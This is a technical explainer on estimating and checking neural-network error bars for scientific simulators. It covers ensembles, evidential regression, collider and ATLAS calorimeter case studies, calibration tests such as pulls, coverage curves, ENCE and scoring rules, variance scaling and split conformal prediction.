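(β/N) · Σⱼ k(Aᵢ, Âⱼ) / Σⱼ k(Âᵢ, Âⱼ)

Aᵢ stands for the outputs of network i on a batch of points. The kernel k is largest when two networks give identical outputs and falls toward zero as they differ. The hats mark values that training holds constant, so the gradient pushes network i away from its neighbours. Comparing outputs works better than comparing weights because two different sets of weights can encode the same function. N is the number of training points, and β sets the strength of this repulsion. In an idealized derivation, β = 1 makes the ensemble a sample from the posterior.

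In 2025 Bahl and colleagues tested five strengths of the penalty, from 0 to 10, on collider amplitudes, using training sets that ranged from 1.2% to 80% of the 1.1 million points. The strength visibly affected the uncertainties only when the training set was smaller than about 10% of the full dataset. For larger sets, a repulsive ensemble behaves much like a plain one.

### Evidential regression

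Evidential regression estimates both parts of the variance from a single run of one network. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced it as a scalable method that needs neither sampling nor training examples from outside the region of interest. The network does not output one μ and one σ. It outputs four numbers that describe a probability distribution over μ and σ² themselves: γ, ν, α and β (this β has nothing to do with the strength of the repulsion). The predicted mean is γ, and ν and α act roughly like counts of imaginary observations that support the mean and the variance. The formulas are

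data variance = β/(α − 1)

model variance = β/(ν(α − 1))

The model variance is the data variance divided by ν. For example, α = 3, β = 0.08 and ν = 4 give a data variance of 0.04 and a model variance of 0.01, so the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.1.

Averaging over all possible μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for the output (a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian). Its centre is γ, its squared scale is β(1 + ν)/(να), and it has 2α degrees of freedom, which control the tails. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of this distribution. However, the distribution has only three parameters and the network has four outputs, so different outputs can produce exactly the same loss.

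In the example, ν could fall from 4 to 1 and β from 0.08 to 0.05 without changing the squared scale of 0.033, so every training point would have the same likelihood. The data variance and the model variance would both become 0.025. The total would still be 0.05, but the model's share would rise from 20% to 50%, and the data give no basis for choosing between the two splits.

The model's share of the uncertainty has to be set some other way. The original method adds a penalty equal to the absolute error times (2ν + α), which discourages strong "evidence" for wrong predictions. Another option is to fix a relation between two outputs, such as ν = 2α. The model's share then depends only on how heavy the tails of the fitted distribution are, which has no obvious connection to how much the fitted function would change with more data.

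The main objection to deep evidential regression concerns what its "epistemic" term measures. A posterior variance has a definite meaning and should shrink to zero as data accumulate, but Haußmann and colleagues warn that the evidential term need not behave like one and may not vanish with infinite data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) concludes that the method is a heuristic and not an exact quantification of uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) finds that evidential measures of model uncertainty are relative and not absolute. A relative measure might still rank inputs by risk, but an error bar needs an absolute scale.

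The total predicted variance can still be useful, because the likelihood constrains it. On the noise-free gg → γγg data, the penalty and the fixed relation were almost equally accurate, with an average relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and both gave a well-calibrated data term. The model term was slightly smaller with the fixed relation, as expected if the rule affects how the variance is split between the two terms.

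### Adding known noise to a collider amplitude

Noise-free data can't show whether σ would pick up real noise, so Bahl and colleagues added some. They replaced each gg → γγg training amplitude with a random draw from a Gaussian centred on the true value, with a width between 0.25% and 10% of that value. They compared a single heteroscedastic network, a Bayesian network and a repulsive ensemble, all with three hidden layers of 128 nodes and trained with the Gaussian loss. They also trained an ensemble on squared error alone. It has no σ output, so its only uncertainty estimate is the spread of its members' predictions.

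The table shows the median predicted uncertainty for mid-sized amplitudes, as a percentage of the amplitude. For the Bayesian network and the repulsive ensemble, this uncertainty is the average σ and excludes the variance of the means.

| Added noise | Single network | Bayesian network | Repulsive ensemble | Spread of ensemble trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
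| 0.25% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 0.5% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| 2% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |

When the added noise was 2% or more, all three methods with the Gaussian loss recovered it to within about 5% of its size. At lower noise, the predicted σ levelled off near 0.5%, which is the misfit of a three-layer network on this amplitude. Noise and misfit are independent, so their variances add, and subtracting the misfit variance from σ² recovers even small amounts of noise. For the single network at 0.5% noise, a predicted σ of 0.68% and a misfit of 0.47% give √(0.68² − 0.47²) = 0.49%.

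The lowest σ a network learns depends on how closely it can fit the simulator. The more accurate architecture, with frame-independent inputs and shared weights, had a misfit of only about 0.005%, so when the researchers added 0.25% noise, it learned a σ of 0.25%.

The spread of the ensemble trained on squared error barely reflected the noise, rising only from 0.74% to 1.4% as the noise went from zero to 10%. Each member learns the average output, and noise in the data changes that average only slightly, so the members continue to agree. Guth and colleagues similarly found that, on their noisy ship simulator, an ensemble without a σ output underestimated its errors, while the same kind of ensemble with one was well calibrated.

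A median can be right even if individual error bars are wrong, so Bahl and colleagues also checked the pulls. The single network and the Bayesian network gave pulls close to a Gaussian of width 1 at every plotted noise level, including zero. The repulsive ensemble's pulls were also close to this Gaussian when noise was substantial, but they were much too narrow without noise.

Those pulls compare the prediction with the noisy output, not with the true amplitude. The mean prediction at a point draws on many neighbouring points, so much of the noise averages out. With 5% noise, the Bayesian network's σ was about 5%, but its model uncertainty was only about 0.6%. The 5% is a fair error bar for another noisy run, but it is probably far too wide for the true amplitude.

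### Why averaging leaves the error bars too wide

The narrow pulls of the ensemble have a simple explanation. Without noise, suppose each network's error at x is a shared part b, which is the same for all the networks, plus an individual part with variance s² that is independent between networks. Each network learns σ² = b² + s². Averaging M networks cancels much of the individual part, so the squared error of the average prediction is about b² + s²/M. But the average of the σ² values is still b² + s², because every σ describes the error of one network. The pulls then have a width of

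√((b² + s²/M) / (b² + s²))

If the networks' errors are independent, b is zero and the width is 1/√M for M networks. With ten networks the width is about 0.32, so the error bars are roughly three times too wide. If the shared and individual parts of the error are equally large, ten networks give a width of 0.74, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.71. With substantial noise the effect disappears, because every prediction misses the noisy output by about the same amount, however many networks are averaged.

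Bahl and colleagues had to multiply every σ from their repulsive ensemble by 0.27 to calibrate the ensemble, which implies that the uncorrected pulls had a width of about 0.27. The members' errors were evidently mostly independent. The average σ and the spread of the members' means were each about 0.45% of the amplitude. Adding the two in quadrature, as the law of total variance prescribes, would increase the error bar to about 0.64% and make the underconfidence worse.

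Dividing σ by √M, where M is the number of networks in the ensemble, assumes that the networks share no error. Bahl and colleagues tried this correction in 2025 and got error bars that were too narrow. The average error of their ensembles fell in proportion to 1/√M at first, then levelled off at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the amplitude.

They traced the shared error to networks that were too small. An ensemble of networks with one hidden layer of 32 nodes overestimated 55% of the amplitudes, and every member was off in the same direction. Its predictions were far too high for the largest amplitudes, where training points are sparse. Training ten times longer didn't help. With three layers of 128 nodes, the overestimates and underestimates were almost balanced.

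The spread of the means has the same problem with shared errors. In the 2024 study, the spread of an ensemble of the more accurate networks matched the error of one randomly chosen member, with either 10% or all of the training data. The corresponding Bayesian network's spread was too small by about a factor of two when it was trained on all the data. For both methods, the spread divided by √M underestimated the error of the average of a large number M of members, because averaging removes only the errors that the members don't share.

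The separate σ network for the ensemble's average prediction is more flexible than a single correction factor, and it greatly improved calibration in the 2025 study. With about 100 members or more, though, the pulls had two peaks, near −1 and +1. Averaging had removed most of the members' individual errors, leaving a smooth shared error that the σ network could learn point by point. An error bar equal to the actual size of the error is informative, but it is no longer the width of a Gaussian. The peaks also mean that the average prediction still contains an error regular enough for another network to learn.

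### Noise in a narrow mass window

Real numerical noise rarely affects all inputs equally. Loop calculations often become unstable near thresholds, where the collision has just enough energy to produce some particle. Bahl and colleagues imitated this in 2025 by adding noise to otherwise exact amplitudes, but only where the combined mass of the three outgoing particles fell within a narrow window around 200 GeV. They tried relative noise levels of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and windows as narrow as 1 GeV on either side.

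The repulsive ensemble's learned σ followed the box shape almost perfectly, jumping to the added noise level at the edges of the window and returning to its noise-free value outside. Inside the window, the pulls were almost perfectly calibrated at 10% noise but not quite Gaussian at 1% and 0.1%. The Bayesian network's σ followed the box equally well, and its pulls were better calibrated.

Evidential regression reproduced the shape less well. At 0.1% noise it missed the sharp edges of the box. When the window was very narrow, it found the boundaries but estimated the amount of noise inside poorly. Its pulls were still well calibrated at all three noise levels. These results come from the version with the fixed relation ν = 2α, because the version with the penalty performed significantly worse.

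The test is favourable to all the methods in one respect, because the network could locate the window from a single input. That input is the logarithm of the combined mass of the two incoming gluons, which equals the combined mass of the outgoing particles. Noise that depended on a complicated combination of inputs would probably be harder to find.

In a harder version of the experiment, the noise was inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold at 200 GeV. At the highest noise level, it was 2% of the amplitude 10 GeV from the threshold and 20% at 1 GeV. The repulsive ensemble again reproduced the noise profile almost perfectly, except for the sharp rise very close to the threshold at the lowest noise level. Evidential regression followed the profile only approximately, and the Bayesian network overestimated σ when the noise was strongest. Between 195 and 205 GeV, all three methods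 gave error bars that were too wide, especially evidential regression at the lowest noise level.

This experiment also revealed a problem with early stopping. When the noise is large at only a few points, those points can land in the training data but not in the validation data, or vice versa. The validation loss may then rise for a while without any overfitting, and early stopping would end training too soon. Bahl and colleagues therefore advise against early stopping in this setting, although it is the usual way to keep σ from collapsing.

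## How are predicted standard deviations checked against held-out errors?

Checking a network's error bars requires the prediction μ, the predicted standard deviation σ and the simulator's output y for each held-out point. These points must not have been used to train the network, decide when to stop training, or rescale σ afterwards. Otherwise the network will look better calibrated than it is.

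Five invented points are enough to show how the tests work.

| σ | Error, μ − y | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.12 | −1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.30 | −1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

### The mean and width of the pulls

The pulls have a mean of −0.24 and a root mean square of 0.94. Three of the five lie between −1 and 1, so the one-σ coverage is 60%, compared with an ideal of 68%. At first, the network seems to predict slightly too low and to have error bars of about the right size.

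Many programs report the standard deviation of the pulls about their mean instead of the root mean square. For the same five points, dividing the sum of squared deviations by five gives a standard deviation of 0.91, and dividing by four, the usual correction for small samples, gives 1.02. The choice of divisor therefore determines whether the network looks slightly underconfident or slightly overconfident.

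Both numbers are averages over the whole test set, so faults can cancel. If a network predicts too high in one half of the input range and too low in the other, the mean pull can be zero. Error bars that are too wide can also offset the effect of bias on coverage. Gaussian pulls with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87 give a one-σ coverage of 68%, the same as pulls with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Haußmann and colleagues therefore want a method to pass both tests, because it can have correct coverage despite bias, or poor coverage without it.

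### How many test points are enough

If the true coverage is p, the coverage measured on n independent test points has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.68 this is 21 percentage points with five test points, 4.7 with 100, and 0.5 with 10,000.

Five held-out points give almost no evidence about calibration. A calibrated network has exactly three of five errors within one predicted standard deviation 32% of the time, and a network whose error bars are too narrow by a factor of 1.5 does so 31% of the time.

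If the pulls (errors divided by their predicted standard deviations) are Gaussian, their standard deviation has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n), or 7% with 100 points. That is precise enough to detect error bars that are 50% too narrow, but not ones that are 10% too narrow. Checking the tails takes far more data, because a calibrated network's 99% intervals should miss only one point in 100 on average, and in 37% of samples of that size they miss none.

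If computing an amplitude takes an hour per point, 100 test points take about four days and 10,000 take more than a year. The formulas also assume that the points are independent. Successive time steps from one plasma simulation tend to have similar errors, so thousands of them may give only as much information as a few dozen independent points.

Haußmann and colleagues define coverage as a probability over repeated draws of the training data and the random choices in training, as well as over new test points. Testing one trained network, even on a large test set, therefore checks only that network. To check the method, particle physicists use "multiclosure" tests, in which they generate many synthetic datasets from a known reference model and repeat the whole fit on each.

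### Width 1 does not mean Gaussian

Pulls that are always exactly +1 or −1 have width 1. Pulls spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 also have width 1, but only 58% of the points fall within one σ.

Heavy tails are the more dangerous case. Suppose the pulls follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to standard deviation 1. About 82% of them lie within one σ, compared with 68% for a Gaussian, so the error bars look cautious. But 1.4% lie beyond three σ, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian, and misses beyond four σ are about 100 times as common as under a Gaussian. These rare misses matter most to a physicist looking for small disagreements between theory and data.

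The pulls also need not be Gaussian. Noise that sums many small random effects tends to be Gaussian, but the misfit to a noise-free simulator is a fixed function of the input, and its distribution over the test set can have any shape. The pulls of the single amplitude networks were close to Gaussian, but the method does not guarantee this.

### Which truth to compare with

If the training labels are noisy, a pull can compare the prediction with a new noisy label, which requires the total σ, or with the noise-free truth, which requires only the uncertainty of the mean. Confusing the two makes a well-calibrated network look miscalibrated. Suppose the Bayesian network trained on collider amplitudes with 5% noise has typical errors of 0.6% relative to the truth, matching its model uncertainty. Dividing these errors by the total σ would give a pull width near 0.12. Dividing the errors relative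 to noisy labels by the model uncertainty alone would give a width of about 8. Haußmann and colleagues make the same point about bias, which is defined only relative to a specified target.

With a real simulator, the noise-free truth is often unavailable. One remedy is to compute the test labels more precisely than the training labels, for instance by running the simulation longer. If σ is supposed to cover only the network's misfit and the labels have a known numerical error s, another remedy is to divide the difference between prediction and label by √(σ² + s²) instead of σ. This counts the noise twice if the network has already learned it as part of σ.

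### The ATLAS calorimeter

The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Precision calibration of calorimeter signals in the ATLAS experiment*, tested learned error bars on a far larger scale. ATLAS is a detector at the LHC whose calorimeter measures the energy that particles deposit in dense material. Software groups neighbouring signals into clusters. Hadrons such as protons and pions leave a smaller signal than electrons depositing the same energy, so each cluster needs a correction.

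A Bayesian network predicts the ratio of signal to deposited energy from 15 properties of the cluster. It corrects a measurement rather than replacing a simulation, but its training data come from a detailed detector simulation, which supplies the true deposited energy. The collaboration trained it on 8.7 million clusters and tested it on 5.3 million others, so sampling error in the pull width is negligible. The target is noisy, mainly because other proton collisions at nearly the same time add to the signal.

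The pulls compare the prediction with the simulated target on a logarithmic scale, and they were centred close to 0. Gaussian curves fitted separately to the left and right sides both had widths below 1, so the collaboration concluded that the uncertainties are conservative. A repulsive ensemble of 50 networks gave nearly the same pulls cluster by cluster, and its σ was mostly within about 10% of the Bayesian network's. This is good evidence that σ is not an artefact of the Bayesian method, but weaker evidence that σ is correct, since both methods used the same data, inputs and form of likelihood.

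A narrow bulk in the pull distribution does not by itself show that the predicted standard deviations are conservative. The distribution has a non-Gaussian tail on its low side, which the collaboration attributes to the logarithm. A Gaussian fitted to the bulk ignores this tail, and the heavy-tailed example above shows that a narrow bulk can accompany too many large misses. The network also predicts a mixture of three Gaussians for each cluster, and the standard deviation of a mixture includes its tails, so a narrow bulk would be expected even from a perfect prediction. Checking the coverage of the full predicted distribution would be a fairer test than comparing the pulls with a single Gaussian.

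The test set was also not quite a random sample. About 3% of all clusters were hard to train on, and the collaboration trained another network to identify them and removed them from both the training and test data. Their share rose from 0.2% with no overlapping collisions to almost 10% at the highest level of overlap. The removed clusters had signals much larger than the deposited energy. A low pull means that the network predicted too small a signal, so keeping these clusters would probably have made the low tail heavier.

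A group of clusters with very large σ gives better evidence that σ is useful. Most lie in or near thin scintillators in a gap between parts of the calorimeter, where the instrumentation is poor. The network evidently learned from the data to predict a large σ where its inputs carry little information.

### Coverage curves

One-σ coverage checks a single interval. A coverage curve checks all of them. For each nominal level p, the tester builds the interval that should contain a share p of the outputs, counts how many it does contain, and plots the observed share against p. For Gaussian error bars the interval is μ ± zσ, with z = 0.67 for 50%, 1.28 for 80% and 1.64 for 90%. The five points give:

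| Nominal level | 50% | 68% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed coverage | 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

A calibrated network's curve follows the diagonal. The curve falls below the diagonal if the network is overconfident and rises above it if the network is underconfident. If the pulls have width 1 but heavy tails, the curve is above the diagonal in the middle and below it close to 100%, so plotting the curve reveals a fault that can't be seen from the width alone.

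Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) proposed a one-sided check that, unlike intervals centred on μ, shows the direction of a bias. It counts how often the output falls below each predicted percentile, which happens too often if the predictions are too high. Camporeale and Carè (2021), in *ACCRUE*, draw the resulting curve without choosing any percentile levels, by converting each output into the probability that the network assigned to smaller values. In a calibrated network, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

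Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, object that σ can pass this check without giving any information about which predictions to trust. If a network returns the same σ for every input, recalibration can widen or narrow the intervals until each contains the right share of a separate dataset, and the calibration curve then lies on the diagonal.

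Levi and colleagues showed that error bars unrelated to the actual errors can still pass a coverage check after recalibration. They drew 50,000 points whose noise level grew with the input, trained a network to predict the mean, and gave each prediction a σ drawn at random between 1 and 10. After they recalibrated σ on 6,000 points, the coverage curve was almost perfectly diagonal.

The objection also holds without recalibration, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the output is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with very heavy tails) centred on zero. The forecast's scale is the absolute value of a second, independent draw from the same Gaussian. The ratio of two such draws follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so every interval has exactly the right coverage, even though the scale is random and unrelated to the error.

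The reply is that average coverage was never meant to measure informativeness and should be reported with a measure of how narrow the intervals are. Levi and colleagues accept that a pass might be fine for a forecaster that openly gives every prediction the same variance. They also found that the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues works well in practice. The objection still rules out using a diagonal calibration curve, especially one drawn after recalibration, as evidence that σ varies in the right way.

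### Error against σ in bins

Levi and colleagues propose the stricter condition that, among all points with the same predicted σ, the root-mean-square error should equal σ. To test this, they sort the test points by σ, split them into bins of equal size, and compare the root-mean-square σ in each bin with the root-mean-square error. A plot of one against the other should follow the diagonal. Random error bars fail this test because the error is about the same in every bin.

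The five points are too few for equal bins, so here each value of σ gets its own.

| Bin | Predicted σ | Root-mean-square error | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 0.1 | 0.092 | 8% |
| Two points | 0.2 | 0.224 | 12% |
| One point | 0.4 | 0.200 | 50% |

The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average of these relative gaps, which is 23%.

A constant σ can still pass the binned test if it equals the overall root-mean-square error, because the error in each bin then matches it apart from sampling fluctuations. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation of σ, its standard deviation divided by its mean. This is zero for a constant σ and 0.61 for the five points. Points with the same σ can come from quite different parts of the input space, so the binned test does not establish local coverage.

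Pernot (2023) showed in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* that even a perfectly calibrated network has an ENCE above zero. Each bin holds a limited number of points, so its measured error fluctuates around σ, and these fluctuations do not cancel because the ENCE averages absolute differences. For Gaussian errors and k points per bin, the expected ENCE is about 1/√(πk), so for a fixed dataset it grows with the square root of the number of bins. Pernot's simulation with 5,000 points in 36 bins gave 5%, which matches the formula. With 100 points split into ten bins, a perfect network would score about 18%.

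Published ENCE values are hard to interpret because they depend on the number of bins. Busk and colleagues reported an ENCE of about 5% for 13,885 predicted molecular energies in 15 bins and considered it low. Pernot computed the ENCE for many bin numbers and fitted a straight line against the square root of the number of bins. The intercept, which should be zero for a calibrated network, was 1.9%, with an uncertainty of 0.3%. So the network was better calibrated than the published figure suggested, but still measurably miscalibrated. On two materials datasets that other researchers had already recalibrated, the intercepts were 6% and 7%.

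Outliers can also distort the check. In the molecular data, a few large errors at high σ inflated the result for a single bin. Pernot suggests checking whether the variance of the pulls in each bin is 1, because this pairs each error with its own σ and was less sensitive to outliers. According to *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024), binning usually limits the effect of extreme values of σ but not of extreme errors.

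Recalibration can make the result of a binned check depend on the arbitrary order of the points in the file. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, often assigns the same σ to many points. Bins of equal size must then split these groups, and the file order determines which points go into which bin, as Pernot shows in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023).

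One response is to fix the number of bins. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which concerns optical pulse signals, cites Pernot's criticisms and uses 15 bins for every method. This is reasonable for ranking methods on one test set, and Pernot recommends identical binning for comparisons. He also agrees that the ENCE measures large miscalibration well if there are few bins. But fixing the number of bins does not help determine whether the best method is calibrated.

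Simulated reference values can be used to test whether an expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is consistent with calibrated σ values. The tester keeps the predicted σ values, repeatedly draws artificial errors that match them, computes the ENCE each time, and checks whether the real ENCE falls within the simulated range. The simulation needs an assumed error distribution, though, and *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) notes that the ENCE is sensitive to heavy-tailed errors.

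### Scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a number that depends on both its error and its σ, and the network's score is the average over the test set. A rule is proper if stating the true distribution gives the best expected score. Both common rules are proper, and for both a lower score is better.

The log score is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, t²/2 + log σ for a pull t, which is also the usual training loss. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the true output. For a Gaussian prediction it is

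CRPS = σ · [t(2Φ(t) − 1) + 2φ(t) − 1/√π]

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The CRPS has the same units as the output, and as σ shrinks to zero it becomes the absolute error.

For the five points, the log score is −1.30 and the CRPS is 0.101. Replacing all five σ values with the root-mean-square error, 0.177, makes the root-mean-square pull exactly 1 and leaves the one-σ coverage at 60%, so neither test detects the loss of variation in σ between points. The log score worsens to −1.23 and the CRPS to 0.103. These differences are too small to be meaningful with five points, but they are in the expected direction.

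The log score penalizes large misses much more heavily than the CRPS does, so heavy-tailed errors affect it more. With σ = 0.1, an error of 0.6 (six σ) contributes 15.7 to the log score, enough to dominate the average over dozens of good predictions, but only 0.54 to the CRPS. Which score is preferable depends on whether the outliers are real failures or bad labels.

A score mixes accuracy with calibration, which is its main weakness as a test of error bars. For example, a calibrated network with a typical error of 0.10 has the same log score as a network with half the error whose error bars are too narrow by a factor of 1.92. The second network's one-σ intervals contain the truth only 40% of the time. Camporeale and Carè give a related example with 1,000 points, where two sets of σ have the same log score but very different coverage curves. Their second set is somewhat artificial, because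 they chose each wrong σ using the error it was supposed to predict.

Moderate miscalibration also has little effect on the scores. Shrinking every σ of a calibrated Gaussian network by 10% raises its expected log score by only 0.012 and its expected CRPS by 0.3%.

In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) generated calibrated predictions for 16 real datasets, then multiplied every predicted standard deviation by 0.9. They counted a measure as having detected this fault if it worsened by at least 3%. Measures that use bins or coverage levels almost always detected it, but scoring rules generally did not.

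Wibbeke and colleagues then multiplied the mean predictions by 0.9. Only the log score reliably worsened, and some other scoring rules improved. This improvement may be correct, although they regard it as a mistake. Their simulated predictions are the true value plus noise of size σ, so multiplying by 0.9 adds a bias but also reduces the noise. If σ is more than about 23% of the true value, the shrunken prediction is more accurate on average, and a rule that measures accuracy should improve.

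They also applied four recalibration methods to networks trained on the real datasets, and nearly every combination of dataset and method improved at least one measure and worsened another. A researcher can therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by reporting only a measure that improved. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) likewise finds that common estimators can badly misstate how much recalibration has helped.

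### Sharpness

Sharpness is how narrow the predicted intervals are. It depends only on the predictions, so it is useful only alongside a coverage check. Among networks with correct coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most useful.

Ben Azizi, Guilloteau and colleagues (2026), in *A Variational Latent-Space Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Spectral Image Emulation*, report both the coverage and the width of prediction intervals for surrogates of a program that simulates the light reflected by vegetation. The uncertainties come from repeated random runs of each network, not from a learned σ. A plain convolutional network's 90% intervals contained the truth 99.3% of the time and had an average width of 0.0063. A more elaborate network that processes whole images had coverage much closer to 90%, at 92.6%, but its intervals were more than four times as wide. The plain network was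 more useful despite its worse coverage, and scaling its intervals by a constant factor could narrow them further.

The order reversed on real satellite images of the ocean. The plain network again had the narrowest intervals, 3.50 wide, but they covered only 47%. The image network's intervals were 9.62 wide and covered 70%. Neither network was calibrated, and here the narrower intervals were overconfident. The test images included land and cloud pixels, which may explain part of the shortfall in coverage.

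Some measures combine width and coverage. The coverage width-based criterion, which Wibbeke and colleagues recommend along with the ENCE, is the average interval width relative to the range of the outputs, multiplied by a penalty if coverage is too low. With the standard setting, the penalty factor is 1 + e^(50d), where d is the shortfall in coverage as a fraction. If a 90% interval covers only 87% of test points, the penalty multiplies the width by 5.5. But with 100 test points, the standard error of a 90% coverage is three percentage points, so on small test sets the criterion can change several-fold by chance. It penalizes excess coverage only through the extra width.

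### Which test detects which fault

For the two scores, "by comparison" means that the fault shows only against a better network's score on the same test points.

| Test | Biased mean | σ wrong by a constant factor | Uninformative σ | Heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the pulls | Yes, unless opposite biases cancel | No | No | No |
| Width of the pulls | Only as a root mean square | Yes | Not after rescaling | No, the width can still be 1 |
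| Coverage curve | Yes, in the one-sided version | Yes | Not after recalibration | Yes, with enough points |
| Error against σ in bins | Yes, but it looks like a σ that is too small | Yes | Random σ yes, constant σ no | No, and outliers distort the bins |
| Log score | By comparison | By comparison, weakly for small factors | By comparison | By comparison, strongly |
| CRPS | By comparison | By comparison, very weakly for small factors | By comparison | By comparison, weakly |
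| Coefficient of variation of σ | No | No | Constant σ yes, random σ no | No |

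## Can error bars be right on average and wrong in particular regions?

They can, because faults in opposite directions cancel in the average. Suppose a network's one-σ intervals contain the truth at 72% of the test points in a crowded region that holds 90% of the points, and at 35% of the points in a sparse region that holds the other 10%. The average coverage is

0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 35% = 68.3%

which looks perfect. If the errors are Gaussian within each region, the error bars are about 8% too wide in the crowded region and too narrow by a factor of 2.2 in the sparse one. The pulls over the whole test set would have a root mean square of 1.12, which a tester could easily mistake for slight overconfidence everywhere.

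### Local coverage

Local coverage is the share of points in one region of the inputs whose interval contains the true value. Average coverage is the mean of the local coverages, weighted by each region's share of the points. Test points for collider amplitudes often follow the collision rate, so few of them fall in the high-energy tail. Poor coverage there then has little effect on the average, although Dubey and colleagues list the tail among the regions where precision matters.

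A noise-free simulator has one answer at each input, and a trained network has one interval there, which either contains the answer or doesn't. Coverage at a single input is therefore 0% or 100%, and local coverage of, say, 68% is possible only over a group of neighbouring inputs. If the regions are small enough, every surrogate for such a simulator fails a test that requires 68% coverage in each region.

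The tester therefore has to choose the regions. Averaging over wide regions can hide faults, just as averaging over the whole test set can, and narrow regions contain few test points. Cutting each of five inputs into ten slices gives 100,000 cells, so even 600,000 test points would average six per cell.

A classifier can search for the faulty regions instead. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, record whether each test point's interval contained the truth and train a classifier to predict this from the inputs. If the classifier does better than always predicting the target coverage, local coverage must be wrong somewhere. In the example above, always predicting 68.3% gives a mean squared error of 0.217, while a classifier that can tell the two regions apart gets 0.204. Braun and colleagues found that modern classifiers detect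 such faults much more reliably than the simple groupings used in older measures.

### Multiplying every σ by one factor

The simplest repair after training is to multiply every σ by the same number α, a step called variance scaling. The best α under the Gaussian loss has a closed form, which *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* gave in 2021 (the medical-imaging paper calls the method σ scaling):

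α² = average of (y − μ)² / σ² over a held-out calibration set

So α is the root-mean-square pull. If it is 1.5 on the held-out data, every error bar becomes 1.5 times as wide.

Networks trained on the Gaussian loss sometimes need almost no correction. In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), networks that predict the energies and forces of groups of atoms had correction factors consistently close to 1 when trained on that loss. Other kinds of error bar have no natural scale and depend on rescaling. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds on simulated airflow around cars. After rescaling on validation data, the intervals from all three had close to the stated coverage on separate test cases of the same kind.

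A single scaling factor cannot correct miscalibration that differs between regions. In the two-region example, variance scaling multiplies every σ by 1.12. Coverage rises from 35% to only 39% in the sparse region and from 72% to 77% in the crowded region. Average coverage is now 74%, which is worse than before the scaling.

One extension is to use a separate scaling factor for each bin. Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, distinguishes two ways of choosing the bins. Binning by predicted σ aims for what he calls consistency, the match between error and σ that the binned test checks. Binning by an input feature aims for what he calls adaptivity, the same match among points with similar inputs, and only adaptivity corresponds to local coverage.

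### Split conformal prediction

Variance scaling gives the right coverage only if the rescaled pulls are Gaussian. The heavy-tailed Student-t pulls in the earlier example already have width 1, so α is 1 and their one-σ coverage stays at 82%. Split conformal prediction avoids the assumption by taking the interval width directly from the sorted errors. For 90% intervals and 99 calibration points, it works as follows:

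1. Train the network, and set aside 99 simulated points that played no part in the training.
2. Calculate the absolute error |y − μ| at each of the 99 points and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Round 0.9 × (99 + 1) up to a whole number, which gives 90, and take the 90th smallest error. Call it q.
4. For any new input x, return the interval μ(x) ± q.

If the 90th smallest error is 0.31, every prediction gets an interval of ±0.31.

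The guarantee follows from counting ranks. When the error at the new point is added to the 99 calibration errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th smallest calibration error. With N calibration points, the coverage is at least the target and, if no two errors are tied, exceeds it by at most 1/(N + 1). This is true however bad the network is and whatever the distribution of its errors.

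The argument requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee no longer applies when the inputs shift, for example when the calibration points come from one energy range and the new point from another.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 99 points, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Dubey and colleagues found that coverage fluctuated strongly with 50 calibration points and stabilized from about 500. With fewer than nine points, a 90% interval has to be infinite, because the rounding rule gives a position past the end of the list of errors.

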